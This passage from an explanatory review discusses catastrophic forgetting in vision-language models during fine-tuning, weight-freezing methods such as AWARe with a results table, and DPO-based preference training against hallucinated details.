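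Training length matters at a fixed learning rate, and in the five-skill study the bias grew with the number of steps. But training length can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Li and colleagues trained for about 80,000 updates, while Qwen2.5-VL was trained on all five skills in only about 1,700. Many small steps did less harm than a few large ones, possibly because small steps partly cancel one another when they respond to noise in the data.

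The answer format probably contributed too. Li and colleagues trained the model to write a single option letter, and their general tests also required one. Training on counting or clock reading instead teaches a model to write numbers, which can worsen its answers in other formats. Tests of whether a model is safe to fine-tune should therefore use several answer formats.

### Freezing the weights that old tasks use most

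Another approach is to estimate which weights matter most to a model's existing abilities and freeze them. Liao, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *AWARe*, do this by measuring activations. They run the pretrained model on a small set of examples and record the outputs of each selected layer. For output k of a layer, they combine its activations a over all the tokens j of one example:

b_k = √(Σ a_jk²)

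They divide this by the length of the vector of all the b values in the layer, so that examples with unusually large activations don't dominate. They then average the result over all the examples to get the importance score of output k.

Suppose a layer has two outputs and an example has two tokens. If the first output's activations are 3 and 4, its b is 5. If the second output's are 0 and 12, its b is 12. The length of (5, 12) is 13, and dividing each b by 13 gives scores of 0.38 and 0.92 for this example.

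AWARe then ranks the outputs of all the selected layers together and freezes the weights that compute, for example, the top 30%. The selected layers are the projector and three of the four attention matrices in each layer of the language model. Everything else stays frozen, including the image encoder and the MLPs. An output can change even if its weights are frozen, because training earlier layers can change its input.

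Liao and colleagues tested AWARe on LLaVA-1.5 with two new tasks, questions about simple drawings (IconQA) and image captions. The table gives the score on each new task and, after the slash, the percentage of the average score on four old tasks that the model kept:

| Method | IconQA | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2 / 100 | 40.4 / 100 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80.2 / 0.2 | 95.6 / 0.0 |
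| LoRA | 63.7 / 73.3 | 110.3 / 81.6 |
| Model Tailor | 81.8 / 83.4 | 117.6 / 89.9 |
| SPIDER | 85.3 / 90.0 | 114.7 / 89.2 |
| LoRASculpt | 85.3 / 91.8 | 120.4 / 88.8 |
| AWARe | 86.9 / 98.4 | 120.9 / 94.2 |

AWARe has the best result in every column, but full fine-tuning is a poor baseline here. One of the old tasks, GQA, contains many yes/no questions, so even random answers in the right form would score well above zero. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in that form, and a lower learning rate might have prevented this.

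AWARe used training examples from the same four old tasks to select which weights to freeze, an advantage that a developer may not have. With examples from MMMU instead, it still kept 97.4% after IconQA and 93.9% after captions, so the advantage was small.

It is less clear how much the importance scores contribute, because the main comparison doesn't include a model that trains the same layers without freezing any outputs. Zhu and colleagues trained the same three attention matrices in LLaVA-OneVision without importance scores, and scores on the general benchmarks didn't fall (+0.2 points). Much of AWARe's retention may therefore come from not training the MLPs.

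The other methods choose what to protect in different ways:

- Model-Dowser, by Hwang, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *Model-Dowser*, scores each weight by multiplying its size, its input activation and the sensitivity of the model's output to it, using prompts that the model generates itself, and freezes the highest-scoring weights.
- SPIDER estimates importance during training from gradients and the size of the weights, which takes a lot of extra memory.
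- Model Tailor fine-tunes the model first and then merges selected new weights into the old model.
- LoRASculpt removes redundant parts of a LoRA correction.

### Training with preference pairs

Preference training gives a text-generating model a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question, often to stop it from inventing details. For a picture of an empty bed, the preferred answer might be "A bed with a blue pillow" and the rejected one "A bed with a blue pillow and a cat." Training with the DPO loss widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, relative to the reference model.

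The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Both answers begin with the same six words, so their probabilities cancel. The comparison is then between the probability of a full stop after "pillow" and the probability of continuing with "and a cat".

Training can widen this gap in two ways. Suppose the model gives "and" a probability of 0.3 after "pillow", and "cat" a probability of 0.05 after "and a". Lowering "cat" to 0.005 makes the rejected answer ten times less likely and removes the invented animal. Lowering "and" to 0.03 makes that answer just as unlikely, but it also teaches the model to stop early and leave out real details. Both changes reduce the loss. Pairs in which the preferred answer is longer would discourage the second change.

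The model can also learn to favour certain answers whatever the picture shows, much as a CLIP model can learn to give a higher score to any text in the style of alt text. *AdPO*, the method for resisting distorted images, addresses this known problem, in which preferences about language dominate and the model ignores the image. The model describes a clean picture and a distorted copy. The description of the clean picture becomes the preferred answer, and the description of the distorted copy becomes the rejected one. A further loss trains the model to give the preferred description for the distorted picture as well, so that it can't succeed merely by rejecting bad text.

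The researchers train the image encoder with a small language model of 450 million parameters and then attach it to larger models. They report almost no loss of performance on clean pictures in captioning and question answering. Those tests are close to the training objective of describing clean pictures accurately, so they provide little evidence about abilities such as reading charts or solving science problems. The language model's weights also stay fixed, which rules out the kind of number bias that Zhu and colleagues found in MLPs.

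*Dynamics Aware Preference Optimization for Vision Language Models* (2026) changes the DPO loss itself. With Δ_w and Δ_l for the preferred and rejected answers' terms, the loss is

−log σ(β(Δ_w − w × Δ_l))

The weight w depends on how easy the rejected answer already is for the model to reject, so training can concentrate on harder cases. The researchers report better stability and answer quality than supervised fine-tuning alone or ordinary DPO. But a model can outperform both and still have lost abilities the original model had. Ruling this out would require scores on general benchmarks from before and after the preference training.

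### What carries over from tasks to preferences

The advice on learning rates and on which weights to train probably carries over best to preference tuning. A preference loss changes the same matrices as a task loss, and a large change to the MLPs can shift the output under either one. The safe learning rate may differ, though, because DPO's gradient shrinks at a different pace than the gradient in supervised fine-tuning. A developer would have to try several rates and compare the models at equal preference accuracy.

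The case for using a model's own answers probably applies here too. *AdPO* uses the model's own answers for both sides of each pair, and the reweighted version of DPO uses them for most of its rejected answers. If the model is already fairly likely to give the preferred answer, it can learn the preference with a smaller change. Pairs written by people or a stronger model may also require it to learn a new style. But DPO often uses a fixed set of pairs, whereas GRPO collects new answers as the model changes, so results from GRPO are only indirect evidence for DPO.

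Training a model to avoid invented details will probably have different side effects from training it to count. Counting teaches a model to write numbers, whereas a preference against invented details is more likely to make its answers shorter or more cautious. Benchmarks with single-letter answers would not detect this. A better test would count both the true and the invented details in the model's descriptions.

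The partial recovery after the counting task does little to explain CLIP's losses on Food101 or ImageNet. CLIP doesn't generate text, and every class text uses the same template, so answering in the wrong form can't have lowered its scores.
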